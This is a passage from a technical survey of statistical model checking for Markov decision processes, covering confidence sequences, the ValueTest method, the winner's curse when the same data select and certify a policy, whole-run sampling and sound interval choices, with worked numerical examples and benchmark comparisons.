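| Tosses | Union bound at every toss | Formula with ln ln n | Gambler's rule |
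|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 billion | 3.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The gambler's rule also has a term that widens the interval as ln n grows, but this term has only a quarter of the weight of the one in the union bound. The rule gives a narrower interval than the ln ln n formula until about a million tosses. Howard and colleagues advise against choosing a method by its long-run rate alone, because making a sequence narrower at some sample sizes makes it wider at others, and few experiments run for more than 100 times their shortest useful length. Over such ranges, methods with a ln n term are often better.

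### Splitting over the model first and over time second

Kueffner and colleagues build these sequences into an algorithm for grey-box MDPs. Earlier algorithms that split the budget correctly divided it first over rounds and then, within each round, over the model. Kueffner and colleagues divide it over the model first, giving each of the N state-action pairs a budget of δ/N for its own confidence sequence. A union bound over the pairs then covers the whole model at all times.

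In the older order, a rarely visited pair's budget shrinks every round, even when the pair gets no new data. With inverse-square shares, its budget in round 20 is only 1/658 of what it would be without repeated checks, even if the pair has been tried only 50 times. In the new order, the reduction depends only on how often the pair has been tried.

The algorithm can also use new data before a round ends. When a simulated run takes an action, the result updates the confidence sequence for that state-action pair, and the next step of robust value iteration can use the new bound. The improved values then guide the choice of actions in the simulation.

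Kueffner and colleagues divide the budget over all pairs, including those with a single next state, which need no estimate. Their largest benchmark, a model of a wireless network, has 355,727 pairs with an average of 1.07 next states, so at most about 7% of the pairs have more than one. Dividing the budget over only those pairs would save up to about a sixth of the samples at δ = 0.1.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use the same order for a different problem. A planetary rover knows where each action leads but must learn from noisy measurements which places are safe. Their bounds hold for all times and places at once, with a union bound only over places and the two measured quantities. A schedule of checks would be awkward because the rover decides where it may go next after every measurement. In tests on grid worlds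 and real Martian terrain data, their algorithm found nearly three times as many safe places as an earlier method and never entered an unsafe one.

### Testing a whole distribution

For a single transition, Kueffner and colleagues use the coin game, counting a move to the given next state as heads. They test two prediction rules, the one above and one that predicts the share of heads so far. If the first toss is heads, that share is 1, so the second rule as printed gives tails probability 0, and the gambler loses everything if tails comes next. The wealth then stays at 0, so no candidate can be removed after that. The implementation presumably avoids predictions of 0, because this rule did well in the benchmarks.

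A pair with several next states would need one such game for each, which would mean splitting its budget again. Kueffner and colleagues avoid this by testing whole distributions. The gambler predicts a probability for every next state, and the wealth is multiplied by the predicted probability of the state that occurred, divided by its probability under the candidate distribution. If the candidate is true, this factor again averages 1.

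The surviving distributions have no simple shape, but value iteration needs only their lowest and highest expected next-step values. Kueffner and colleagues prove that the distribution with the lowest value has the form

Q(r) = c · N(r) / (η + V(r))

where N(r) is how often next state r has occurred, V(r) is its current value, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only η is unknown. A smaller η moves more probability to next states with low values, which also raises the gambler's wealth against Q. The algorithm therefore searches for the η at which the wealth is exactly 1/δ. However many next states there are, this is a search for one number, and repeated halving of an interval finds it quickly. Kueffner and colleagues call the method ValueTest.

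In the network example, 600 of 1,000 broadcasts reached a relay with value 0.8, 300 reached the receiver and 100 were lost. Suppose δ = 0.1 and the gambler's predictions start at 1/3 for each next state. The search gives η of about 1.74 and probabilities of 0.586, 0.272 and 0.142, so the expected value is at least 0.740. The table compares this bound with others from the same data.

| Method | Valid at | Lower bound |
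|---|---|---|
| Three Hoeffding intervals | one sample size | 0.735 |
| Three separate coin games | all sample sizes | 0.738 |
| ValueTest | all sample sizes | 0.740 |
| Three Clopper-Pearson intervals | one sample size | 0.756 |

Applying ValueTest to the whole network, with δ/3 for each of its three pairs, gives a delivery probability between about 0.71 and 0.84. The one-time Hoeffding analysis of the same 3,000 samples gave 0.70 to 0.86. The engineer can now check after every message and still gets a narrower range.

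Kueffner and colleagues say that ValueTest avoids estimating probabilities. It does not compute an interval for any single transition, but its guarantee still relies on a set that contains the true distribution with probability 1 − δ. Value iteration can therefore safely reuse the same data to compute new values.

The formula gives a probability of 0 to next states that are possible but have not yet occurred, because their N(r) is 0. Kueffner and colleagues assign any remaining probability to the unseen state with the worst value, but the formula's probabilities already add up to 1, so nothing remains. The search has to choose that state's probability together with the others. For example, if all 100 messages arrive but a loss is possible, the lower bound on delivery at δ = 0.1 should be 0.933, not 1. The code probably handles this correctly, since Kueffner and colleagues compared its results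 with a separate implementation and tested each method's error rate statistically.

### Results on single distributions

In their first experiment, Kueffner and colleagues compared the methods on nearly uniform and uneven distributions with 2, 5, 10 and 50 next states. For each type, they generated 20 distributions and 40 random value functions, drew 100,000 samples from each distribution, and measured the width of the range for the expected value at 90% confidence. They also included a Clopper-Pearson analysis that uses its whole error budget at a single sample size.

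ValueTest was always among the best methods, and it sometimes gave a narrower range than the one-time Clopper-Pearson analysis. With 50 next states, the Clopper-Pearson analysis splits its budget 50 ways and assumes that all 50 estimates are wrong in the least favourable direction at once. ValueTest rules out many of these combinations of errors because all 50 estimates are very unlikely to be wrong together. This helps little when there are few next states, as in the broadcast example.

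Methods that use ordinary intervals at checks spaced further and further apart did well at those checks but did not improve between them. Hoeffding-based sequences were too conservative, while sequences that adapt to the observed variance did well on every type of distribution.

### The benchmark on whole models

The second experiment compared 20 methods on models from standard collections. An appendix lists 15 models with between 62 and 345,120 states. Kueffner and colleagues ran each method ten times on each model, with a limit of 120 seconds per run, and counted the samples it needed to reach a set precision. For each model, they divided each method's average count by that of the best method. A method's score is the geometric mean of these ratios over all models, so a method that was best on every model would score 1.

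| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| ValueTest | 1.3 |
| Coin games, either prediction rule | 1.5 |
| Hoeffding intervals, checked after every sample | 3.3 |
| Best older-style pipeline (Clopper-Pearson) | 5.9 |
| Older-style pipeline with Hoeffding intervals | 6.8 |
| Weakest confidence sequence (Hoeffding with betting) | 11 |
| 2019 algorithm by Ashok and colleagues | 50 |

The paper's summary reports 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art. That figure compares the 2019 algorithm with whichever method was best on each model. The 2019 algorithm needs about 38 times as many samples as ValueTest alone (50/1.3), and the best older-style pipeline needs about 4.5 times as many as ValueTest. The paper's version of the 2019 algorithm also included some later improvements.

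Better statistics explain only part of the gain. Both Hoeffding methods in the table use inverse-square shares, so the drop in score between them, from 6.8 to 3.3, comes from the new design alone. Kueffner and colleagues suspect that frequent updates help the simulation concentrate on the parts of the model that matter. Replacing Hoeffding intervals with ValueTest then reduces the score by a further factor of 2.5.

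The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | ValueTest | Best older-style pipeline | 2019 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| csma | 21,300 | 27,300 | 389,700 |
| manymecs | 400,600 | 465,300 | 1.9 million |
| firewire_dl | 139,300 | 312,000 | timeout |
| evade-mdp | 317,300 | 4.5 million | 10 million |
| consensus-mec | 478,500 | 94 million | timeout |

On a Pac-Man model, the older pipeline needed 34,000 samples, fewer than ValueTest's 46,800. ValueTest's advantage over the coin games was greatest on evade-mdp, where a pair has almost three next states on average. There the coin game with the gambler's rule needed 1.3 million samples, about four times as many as ValueTest.

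Kueffner and colleagues counted a timeout as twice the result of the worst method on that model. The scores of methods that often timed out therefore depend partly on this convention, and the true ratios could be higher or lower. ValueTest timed out on one model, a random grid, and without that model its score would be 1.1. On another wireless network model, the 2019 algorithm and all six older-style pipelines timed out, although the required precision was only 0.9. A range that wide gives almost no information about a probability, but the model counts as much towards the score as those with a required precision of 0.05.

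The time limit also affects a comparison meant to measure how many samples each method needs. Kueffner and colleagues focus on samples because real systems are usually slow or expensive to run, and each of their methods can process thousands of updates per second. If samples are very quick and inexpensive to collect, they recommend a simpler sequence with a closed formula.

### Systems that change

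All these guarantees assume that the transition probabilities stay the same while the data arrive. Kueffner and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work and point to *Alignment Monitoring*, a 2025 paper by Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues.

Some confidence sequences remain valid when the probabilities change, but they then estimate something other than the current probability. Howard and colleagues give one for bounded observations that covers the average of all the probabilities so far. If a robot's wheels slip with probability 0.1 in the first 1,000 tries and 0.3 in the next 1,000, this sequence covers the average, 0.2. A verifier who used that average as the current probability would underestimate the risk.

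A confidence sequence can, however, reveal that p has changed. If p is constant, then with probability at least 1 − δ it is never ruled out, so at least one candidate always remains. If every candidate is ruled out, p has almost certainly changed, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ.

The alarm can come late, though. In the robot example, with the gambler's rule and δ = 0.1, the interval after the first 1,000 tries ends at about 0.136. If the slipping probability then jumps to 0.3, it typically takes about 500 more tries to eliminate every candidate. If the jump comes after 100,000 tries, the alarm takes about 4,000 more. Until then, the interval excludes the current slipping probability, and any guarantee calculated from it may be wrong.

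## Choosing a controller and certifying it from the same data

A stated confidence level can fail when the analyst uses the same data to choose a policy and then to certify it, even if the analyst looks at the data only once.

Suppose an engineer has 20 candidate policies, each of which succeeds with probability 0.9. The engineer runs each policy 1,000 times, computes a separate 95% lower bound for each from its own runs, and reports the policy with the highest bound. That bound is wrong whenever at least one of the 20 is above 0.9. If each bound fails with probability exactly 0.05 and the runs are independent, this has a probability of

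1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The engineer states 95% confidence, but the reported bound is correct only 36% of the time. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The error is small in this example. The best-looking policy typically succeeds in about 917 runs, which gives a lower bound of about 0.901. The error grows with fewer runs or more candidates. The winner's curse is strongest when the candidates are almost equally good. If one policy is far better than the others, it is chosen almost regardless of chance, and its bound fails only about 5% of the time.

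### Optimism in an estimated model

The same bias appears when an analyst treats the observed transition shares as exact, finds the best policy in that model, and reports the policy's value in that same model. *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with one state and two actions, both with a true average reward of zero. The analyst picks the action with the higher observed average. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the analyst tries each action n times, the chosen action looks better than it is by about 1/√(πn) on average, or 0.056 for n = 100.

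They also measured the bias with data from a mail-order company, which repeatedly decides which customers should get a catalogue. Their MDP has 64 states, based on a customer's past purchases, and its value is the discounted profit per customer. They estimated a model from 1% of the data, found its best policy, and evaluated that policy again with the other 99%. The first estimate was higher than the second by about $2.12 on average, or 6.3% of the best achievable value of $33.59.

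For the company's existing policy, the average bias at the same sample size was only about 0.4%, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.3%. Optimisation therefore added a bias almost twice as large as that standard deviation. If the optimised policy's estimates vary about as much, an ordinary 95% interval would miss the true value roughly half the time.

With 20% of the data, the bias fell to 1.6%. The chosen policy was also about 0.9% worse than the best one. A valid bound prevents the analyst from overstating a policy's value, but it cannot make up for choosing a worse policy.

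### One event that covers every policy

An interval MDP for the whole model avoids the winner's curse, because its bounds hold for all policies at once. If V(π) is the true value of policy π and L(π) its lowest value over all models inside the intervals, then

P( L(π) ≤ V(π) for every π ) ≥ 1 − δ

The words "for every π" are inside the probability statement, just as "for every n" is in the definition of a confidence sequence. The analyst can therefore choose the policy with the highest L(π) and report that value without further correction, even though the choice depends on the data.

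*Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) relies on the same kind of event for a learner that changes its policy every episode.

The union bound over transitions covers every policy at once, so the number of policies doesn't affect how many samples are needed. A model with 100 states and two actions per state has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, but only 400 transitions if each action has two possible next states. Splitting δ = 0.05 over the 400 transitions takes about 2.6 times as many samples per state-action pair as a single Hoeffding interval of the same width.

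### How the analyst can lose this protection

Some analysts choose a policy first and then build intervals only for the states it visits. Suppose the initial state offers 20 actions, each of which succeeds or fails immediately. Each policy is then a single state-action pair, and giving the whole error budget to the chosen pair raises the probability of error back to 64%. Every pair that a candidate policy might use needs its own share of the budget, unless the guarantee is Bayesian, as in the method by Lobo and colleagues.

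The analyst can make a similar mistake after building a valid interval MDP, by computing a tighter lower bound from only the recorded runs of the chosen policy because the original bound seems too conservative. The interval MDP's guarantee doesn't cover this new bound, so the winner's curse applies to it.

Merging states based on the test results can also invalidate the intervals. Suppose a robot slips with probability 0.1 on each of 20 road segments, and an engineer tests each segment 100 times, then merges the ten with the fewest slips into one "safe" state. Those ten typically have about 77 slips in 1,000 tries, and the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for that count has an upper limit of about 0.095, below the true value. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, describes the same problem for regression trees, which use the outcomes to divide the data into groups, so the usual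 confidence interval for a group's average no longer has its stated coverage.

Pruning actions is harmless if it only restricts the policy, because the intervals for the remaining actions stay valid. It is a problem if the analyst gives the pruned actions' share of the budget to the remaining ones and recomputes their intervals from the same data.

Finally, an engineer may respond to a failed check by collecting more data, finding a new policy and testing again with the full δ. This is a form of the repeated checking discussed earlier, and new data alone do not solve it. Henriques, Martins and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes*, published an algorithm with this weakness. It checks whether the probability of some bad event stays below a threshold under every policy, in these steps:

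1. Start with a policy that picks actions at random, and simulate runs.
2. Make the actions that most often led to the bad event more likely, and repeat.
3. Turn the result into a deterministic policy and test it on new runs.
4. If the test finds that the policy exceeds the threshold, report a counterexample. Otherwise, start the search again.

If each search finds a good enough policy with probability p, the chance of missing a counterexample falls to η after log η / log(1 − p) searches. But every test can also report a counterexample that doesn't exist. If each test has a 1% chance of doing so, ten tests have up to about a 9.6% chance of producing at least one false counterexample. Henriques and colleagues used between five and ten searches and did not adjust the tests for this. D’Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*,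 object that the repeated tests will eventually give wrong results.

### Correcting for the number of policies

D'Argenio and colleagues instead adjust each test or estimate for the number of policies they try. Their method draws policies at random and represents each by an integer. At every step of a run, it combines this integer with the states visited so far and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which picks the action. The same integer and history always give the same action, so even a policy that depends on the whole history takes almost no storage.

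To estimate the success probabilities of M policies to within ε, all at once and with total failure probability δ, each policy needs

N = ( ln 2 − ln(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M)) ) / (2ε²)

runs. This is Hoeffding's formula with the multiplicative split, which is valid here because the policies have independent runs. For ε = δ = 0.01, a single policy needs 26,492 runs, while each of 4,000 policies needs 67,937, or about 2.6 times as many. The same split also repairs repeated tests. With ten tests and a total error of 1%, each may have an error of 1 − 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.1%.

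In *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2014) use the same formula for expected rewards. They state the error as a percentage of the reward's possible range because that range is often unknown.

Testing all 4,000 policies equally takes about 270 million runs, most of them for policies that are clearly not the best. The "smart sampling" algorithm by D'Argenio and colleagues first uses short tests to look for promising candidates. It then repeatedly simulates the remaining candidates with new runs and discards the worse half. On a wireless network model, this reduced the total to 1.2 million runs.

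The last round uses new runs, so the final estimate needs a correction only for the policies still in that round. With 100,000 runs per round and ε = δ = 0.01, the algorithm can reach the required confidence only when three or fewer policies remain.

The guarantee covers only the policies that the algorithm has sampled. It can certify that one of them succeeds with a certain probability, but the sampling may have missed a much better or much worse policy. If good policies are very rare, random sampling may take too long to find one.

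Suppose an optimiser uses one data set both to decide which 30 policies to examine and to pick the best. Correcting for 30 policies is not enough, because other data could have led the optimiser to different ones. The correction has to cover every policy the optimiser could have reached, unless each policy is evaluated on its own new runs after the search proposes it.

### Testing on fresh data

The most direct remedy is to choose the policy with one part of the data and certify it with the rest. Mannor and colleagues recommend this for their catalogue problem. The chosen policy is fixed before the second part is used, so an ordinary bound is valid and the analyst doesn't need to know how many policies the search considered.

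Suppose the analyst has n runs for each of M policies and keeps a share h of them for certification. The one-sided Hoeffding margins for the two remedies are

correction: √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) )

fresh data: √( ln(1/δ) / (2hn) )

With h = 1/2, the two margins are equal when M = 1/δ. For δ = 0.05, this is 20 policies, the number in the opening example, where both margins are about 0.055. Without any correction, the margin would be 0.039, but the bound would be invalid. With more than 20 policies, holding out half the data gives the smaller margin but leaves less data for choosing a good policy.

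Fresh data are much more useful if the engineer can still decide which policy to run. The engineer could run each of the 20 policies 500 times, choose one, and run it 10,000 more times. The total is still 20,000 runs, but the margin falls to about 0.012.

With fresh data, the analyst of an interval MDP can also build intervals for only the state-action pairs that the chosen policy can use. When states have several actions, this leaves fewer pairs to test, so the analyst can test each one more often. The intervals certify only this policy, so the analyst can't use them to look for a better one.

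Once an engineer uses a test result to change the policy, the test set is no longer independent of the policy. An engineer who expects to test up to five policies on the same set can allow each test a failure probability of δ/5, provided that the policies don't depend on earlier results. If they do, each new policy needs new data as well as its share of δ.

Fresh data can't correct a mistake that affects the analysis of both parts of the data. Mannor and colleagues warn that if the analyst assumes the wrong mathematical form for the transition probabilities, the errors in the two parts are related, and the second evaluation is biased too. Merging states that behave differently could have the same effect.

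### Counting the samples that determined the policy

In *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023) use all the data both to choose a policy and to certify it, and they account for how strongly the data influenced the choice. Their data are N sampled models, such as a drone's MDP under different wind conditions. They look for a single policy whose lowest success probability over all N models is as high as possible, and then bound the risk that its success probability in a new model is below that minimum.

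Often only a few models determine the result. Suppose the analyst would have found the same policy and the same lowest value from s of the N models, called the support samples. The other N − s models then work like fresh data. If the true risk is above ε, the probability that the policy reaches that value in all of them is at most (1 − ε)^(N−s).

The analyst can't know beforehand which models will be the support samples. A union bound therefore has to cover all C(N, s) groups of s models, and the possible values of s. Setting

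N · C(N, s) · (1 − ε)^(N−s) = β

gives

ε = 1 − ( β / (N · C(N, s)) )^(1/(N−s))

This combines the two previous remedies by testing on the models that didn't influence the choice and correcting for the number of ways to pick those that did. For N = 200, β = 0.00001 and s = 7, the risk bound is 0.209. Rickard and colleagues also use a sharper theorem by Garatti and Campi, which lowers the bound to 0.147. That theorem requires the problem to be non-degenerate, meaning that the samples whose individual removal would change the solution are enough on their own to reproduce it.

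They compared three approaches on 200 sampled models for each benchmark. The table shows the drone with all wind directions equally likely.

| Approach | Promised success probability | Risk bound | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each model, wind known | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.003 |
| Separate policy for each model, wind unknown | 0.301 | none | 0.749 |
| One policy, gradient search | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.077 |
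| One policy from an interval MDP | 0.065 | 1 | 0.015 |

The first approach, by Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, guarantees only that a suitable policy exists for each new model. When Rickard and colleagues computed a policy for one wind condition and used it in another, it missed the guaranteed value about 75% of the time.

The interval MDP, by contrast, can have too many support samples to give a useful risk bound. Each of its intervals runs from the lowest to the highest probability in the 200 models, so any model that sets the end of at least one interval counts as a support sample. In a large MDP, almost every model does, so few or no models are left for testing. The risk bound was 1 on every standard benchmark, although the observed risk was never above 2%.

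For the gradient search, Rickard and colleagues count only the models in which the policy's success probability equals the lowest value. This count can be too low. Suppose policy A succeeds with probability 0.8 in one sampled model and more often in all the others, while policy B almost always fails in one other model and succeeds with probability 0.9 in the rest. The analyst chooses A, and the count is one. But without the model in which B fails, the analyst would have chosen B, so that model also determined the choice.

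The problem doesn't arise for policies that make one random choice at the start between complete deterministic policies, because their optimisation is linear. The gradient search uses policies that choose at random in every state, and their optimisation problem can have several local maxima. Rickard and colleagues also don't prove that their search converges, and leave this to future work. A test on fresh models would be valid in either case.

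### The three remedies on the same 200 models

Scenario bounds allow a direct comparison. For M policies fixed in advance, the union bound gives a risk of

ε = 1 − (β/M)^(1/N)

The table applies each remedy to 200 sampled models with β = 0.00001. The last three rows use the sharper theorem.

| Remedy | Models used for the choice | Risk bound |
|---|---|---|
| None needed, one policy fixed in advance | 0 | 0.056 |
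| Correction for 20 policies | 200 | 0.070 |
| Correction for 1,000 policies | 200 | 0.088 |
| Correction for 2¹⁰⁰ policies | 200 | 0.332 |
| Test on 100 fresh models | 100 | 0.109 |
| Counting, 3 support samples | 200 | 0.109 |
| Counting, 7 support samples | 200 | 0.147 |
| Counting, 66 support samples | 200 | 0.516 |

For a short list of candidates, correction is the best remedy and leaves all the models available for choosing a policy. Holding out half the models becomes better when there are more than 1/β policies, which is 100,000 here. A search over all deterministic policies easily exceeds that number, even for a small MDP.

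Counting gives a lower risk bound than the even split only if there are fewer than three support samples. The policies that Rickard and colleagues learned had risk bounds of at least 0.147, which corresponds to seven support samples. Testing on 100 fresh models would have given a lower bound every time, but the policy would have been learned from half as many models. The highest bound below 1 was 0.516, for a consensus protocol, which corresponds to 66 support samples. For a file-transfer protocol, the bound was 1.

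An analyst could also hold out 150 models and learn from 50, which lowers the risk bound to 0.074. Mannor and colleagues note that a larger test set tightens the bound but leaves less data for the search, which can result in a worse policy. The analyst must choose the split before seeing the test results.

### Recent work on intervals for winners

Correcting for all 20 policies is wasteful if most of them never had a realistic chance of coming out best. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) describes a correction that uses a small part of the failure budget to identify the policies that could plausibly have come out best, then computes an interval valid for all of them at once. This accounts for the chance of excluding the wrong policies, which simply dropping candidates that look bad does not.

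In the opening example, suppose a first step uses a tenth of the budget and leaves three of the 20 policies. Splitting the rest of the budget three ways would give a Hoeffding margin of about 0.046, compared with 0.055 for the full correction. If one policy is clearly the best and there is enough data, the method's interval becomes as narrow as if the analyst had fixed that policy in advance.

All the guarantees so far average over the policies that might win. A bound can be correct 95% of the time overall but nearly always wrong in the rare cases where a poor policy wins by luck. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee that holds separately for each possible winner. Earlier methods of this kind could produce very wide intervals. A later hybrid limits the width by combining such a method with an interval that covers all candidates. A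 verifier who only has to limit the total rate of false certificates doesn't need this guarantee.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the decision. Removing bias from the chosen option's estimated value is a different aim from minimising regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. A certificate concerns the first aim, so a policy can have a valid certificate even if a better policy was available.

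Data carving is a compromise between reusing all the data and holding some out. The analyst adds random noise to the estimates before choosing an option, so that the choice reveals less about the original data. The analyst then uses all the original data to compute an interval for the chosen option, adjusting for its having won the noisy comparison. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) compares carving with other 95% intervals for the chosen option and develops a version that works with p-values.

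That comparison assumes independent, normally distributed estimates with a known variance. Success counts for policies meet these conditions only approximately, and estimates for policies that share transition data are not independent. The 2025 method for policy values also relies on large samples. For a guarantee that holds at a fixed sample size, the analyst still needs an interval MDP that covers every policy or one of the three remedies above.

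## Sampling whole runs instead of combining transitions

When the policy is fixed, an engineer can estimate the probability that the system satisfies the property without estimating any transitions. Each complete run either satisfies the property or doesn't, so n independent runs are like n tosses of a single coin. Whole-run sampling uses the share of runs that satisfy the property as the estimate, and computes one confidence interval with the whole failure budget δ. It requires no list of states and no Markov assumption.

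### One task measured in two ways

Suppose a task has ten steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and the task fails as soon as one step fails. The true success probability is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. One engineer tries each step 10,000 times and combines the results, while another observes 10,000 complete runs. The effort is similar, because the first engineer tries 100,000 steps and the second observes about 96,000. Assume δ = 0.05 and the observed shares equal the true probabilities.

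To combine the steps, the first engineer allows each step's interval a 0.005 probability of being wrong. The Hoeffding half-width is √(ln(400)/20,000), or 0.0173, so each step succeeds with probability at least 0.9727. The lower bound for the task is 0.9727¹⁰, or 0.758, and the upper bound is 1 because every step's interval reaches 1. The second engineer has one estimate with a half-width of √(ln(40)/20,000), or 0.0136.

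| Method | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Steps combined, δ/10 each | 0.758 to 1 | 0.876 to 0.928 |
| Steps combined, full δ each (not a valid 95% range) | 0.788 to 1 | 0.885 to 0.921 |
| Whole runs | 0.891 to 0.918 | 0.898 to 0.910 |

The middle row shows the result if splitting the budget did not loosen the bounds. The Hoeffding lower bound would rise only from 0.758 to 0.788, still far below 0.891. Most of the loss comes from assuming that all ten estimates are at the worst ends of their intervals at once. Independent errors partly cancel, so ten errors of similar size typically add up to about √10, or 3.2, times one of them. The combined bound allows for ten times. In the Clopper-Pearson column, the range in the middle row is 3.1 times as wide as the range from whole runs.

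Hoeffding intervals overstate the disadvantage of combining, because their width doesn't account for how little a share near 0.99 varies. With Clopper-Pearson intervals, the combined range is 4.7 times narrower and the whole-run range only 2.3 times narrower, but the combined range is still about 4.5 times as wide as the whole-run range.

The step data are as informative as data from whole runs, since the product of the ten observed shares has the same typical error, 0.0029, as the share of successful runs. If the step data come from complete runs, the two estimates are identical because the intermediate counts cancel. For example, if 9,900 of 10,000 runs pass the first step and 9,801 of those pass the second, the product begins with (9,900/10,000) × (9,801/9,900), and the 9,900s cancel. After all ten steps, the product equals the number of runs that finish divided by the number that start.

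The first engineer can therefore recover the narrow range without new tests by joining the first recorded result for every step into one artificial run, the second results into another, and so on. If the Markov assumption holds, these 10,000 artificial runs have the same distribution as real ones, so the whole-run interval applies to them. The engineer only has to match the results by a rule that ignores whether they were successes.

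### Which intervals to trust

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) examines the interval methods that whole-run tools use. The paper calls a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as stated, whatever that value is. The Wald interval, the textbook normal approximation, is unsound. So are the Wilson, Agresti-Coull, arcsine and logit intervals, which reach the stated level only on average over all possible values.

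The Wald interval can fail badly for reliable systems. If a system succeeds with probability 0.99, 50 runs have about a 60% chance of containing no failures. The Wald interval is then the single point 1, which excludes the true probability.

Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper-Pearson intervals. For a chosen precision, they suggest calculating the number of runs in advance, assuming the worst case, an observed share of 1/2. A margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence then requires 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding's inequality. Sampling until the interval looks narrow enough would be a form of repeated checking.

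They also describe a valid two-step method, which allocates part of δ to a rough estimate and uses that estimate to plan the remaining runs. In the ten-step task, the engineer could allocate 0.01 of the 0.05 to an estimate from 1,000 runs. With 904 successes, the rough interval would exclude values below about 0.877, so the engineer would no longer have to plan for the worst case of 1/2. About 4,600 more runs would be enough, for a total of about 5,600 instead of 9,701.

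Many tools fall short of these recommendations. The published version of *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* compares the default methods of 11 tools. When the user sets the number of runs, five of eight tools use a sound method for probabilities. When the user sets the precision, only two of ten do, and both use the inefficient Hoeffding bound. The model checker PRISM uses unsound Student's t intervals in both cases. Budde and colleagues changed their own tool, modes, to use Clopper-Pearson intervals in both cases.

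Their experiments tested expected rewards, such as the average number of messages a protocol sends. On 44 benchmark problems, they repeated a 95% confidence analysis 5,000 times, using 1,000 runs each time. Normal intervals contained the true value significantly less than 95% of the time on ten problems, and only 90.8% of the time in the worst case. A rule that stops sampling once the normal interval is narrow enough was correct only 72.3% of the time on one problem.

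Rare large rewards cause even bigger errors. In a constructed example, a run earns 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise nothing, so the average is 1. Normal intervals from 500 runs contained this average only 39% of the time, because in the other 61% no run earned the reward.

If rewards have known limits, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the whole distribution of rewards. To get a lower bound on the average, the analyst replaces the rewards of the highest-earning runs, a share √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the total, with the lowest possible reward. With 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05, this share is 1.36%. The resulting interval always lies inside Hoeffding's, and in the experiments it was 1.72 times narrower on average. If a loop can keep adding rewards, a single run has no practical upper limit, so the method gives only a lower bound on the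 average.

### Runs that might never end

An analyst checking "delivered within 1,000 steps" can stop each run after 1,000 steps, but "ever delivered" may have no natural stopping point. Stopping too early may count a run as a failure when it would have succeeded later. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that no sample-efficient algorithm can give a PAC guarantee in every environment for a temporal-logic property with no finite horizon, so some additional knowledge is necessary.

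The algorithm in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2017) needs only p_min, a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities of a Markov chain. It monitors each run and looks for a set of states in which the run keeps circulating. It rules out an exit from this set with the same kind of test that the 2019 algorithm by Ashok and colleagues uses for end components.

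A run may circulate in several such sets before reaching its final one. Daca and colleagues therefore give the i-th set an error probability of δ′/2ⁱ, where δ′ is the allowed error for one run. The i-th set then requires

k = ( i + log₂(1/δ′) ) / ( −log₂(1 − p_min) )

visits to each state. With p_min = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.001, this is about 760 visits for the first set and 69 more for each later one.

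A mistaken stop can only turn a success into a failure, so the expected share of successes lies between the true value minus δ′ and the true value. The analyst can correct for this by adding δ′ to the upper end of the interval, without using any of δ. A Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.898 to 0.910 would become 0.898 to 0.911.

The method works well when runs quickly reach small final sets. Daca and colleagues tested whether reachability probabilities exceeded given thresholds, with a time limit of 15 minutes. For a security protocol with 1,719 trillion states, their method took 31 seconds, while PRISM's numerical analysis of the full model timed out. For a protocol with 10 billion states and a p_min below one in a million, their method took 570 seconds and PRISM took 1.4 seconds. Their method timed out on a 39-state chain designed to produce many misleading sets, which PRISM solved in two seconds.

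### Rare failures reverse the verdict

Suppose an accident happens only if three independent safeguards fail at the same time, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. The true accident probability is one in a billion. An engineer tests each safeguard 10,000 times and sees ten failures of each. With a third of δ = 0.05 per safeguard, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 0.00192. The accident probability is therefore at most

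0.00192³ ≈ 7.1 × 10⁻⁹

or about one in 140 million, with 95% confidence.

Testing the whole system 30,000 times would almost certainly produce no accident. The 95% upper limit would then be 1 − 0.05^(1/30,000), or about one in 10,000. To certify a limit of one in 140 million directly, the engineer would need about 420 million runs without an accident.

The combined bound again assumes the worst case for every component, but this does little harm here. Each upper limit is about twice the true failure probability, so their product is about seven times too high but still tiny. The choice of interval matters more, because Hoeffding's margin of 0.0143 is over 14 times the failure probability and would raise the bound to about one in 280,000.

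This advantage requires the safeguards to fail independently. If a power cut disables all three once in a million uses, accidents are at least 140 times as frequent as the certified limit allows. The component tests would hardly reveal this, because each safeguard's failure rate would rise only from 0.001 to about 0.001001. The failure budget covers bad luck in sampling but not errors in the model. Runs of the complete system include such common causes of failure, and about three million runs without an accident would certify a limit of one in a million.

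### Questions that need a model

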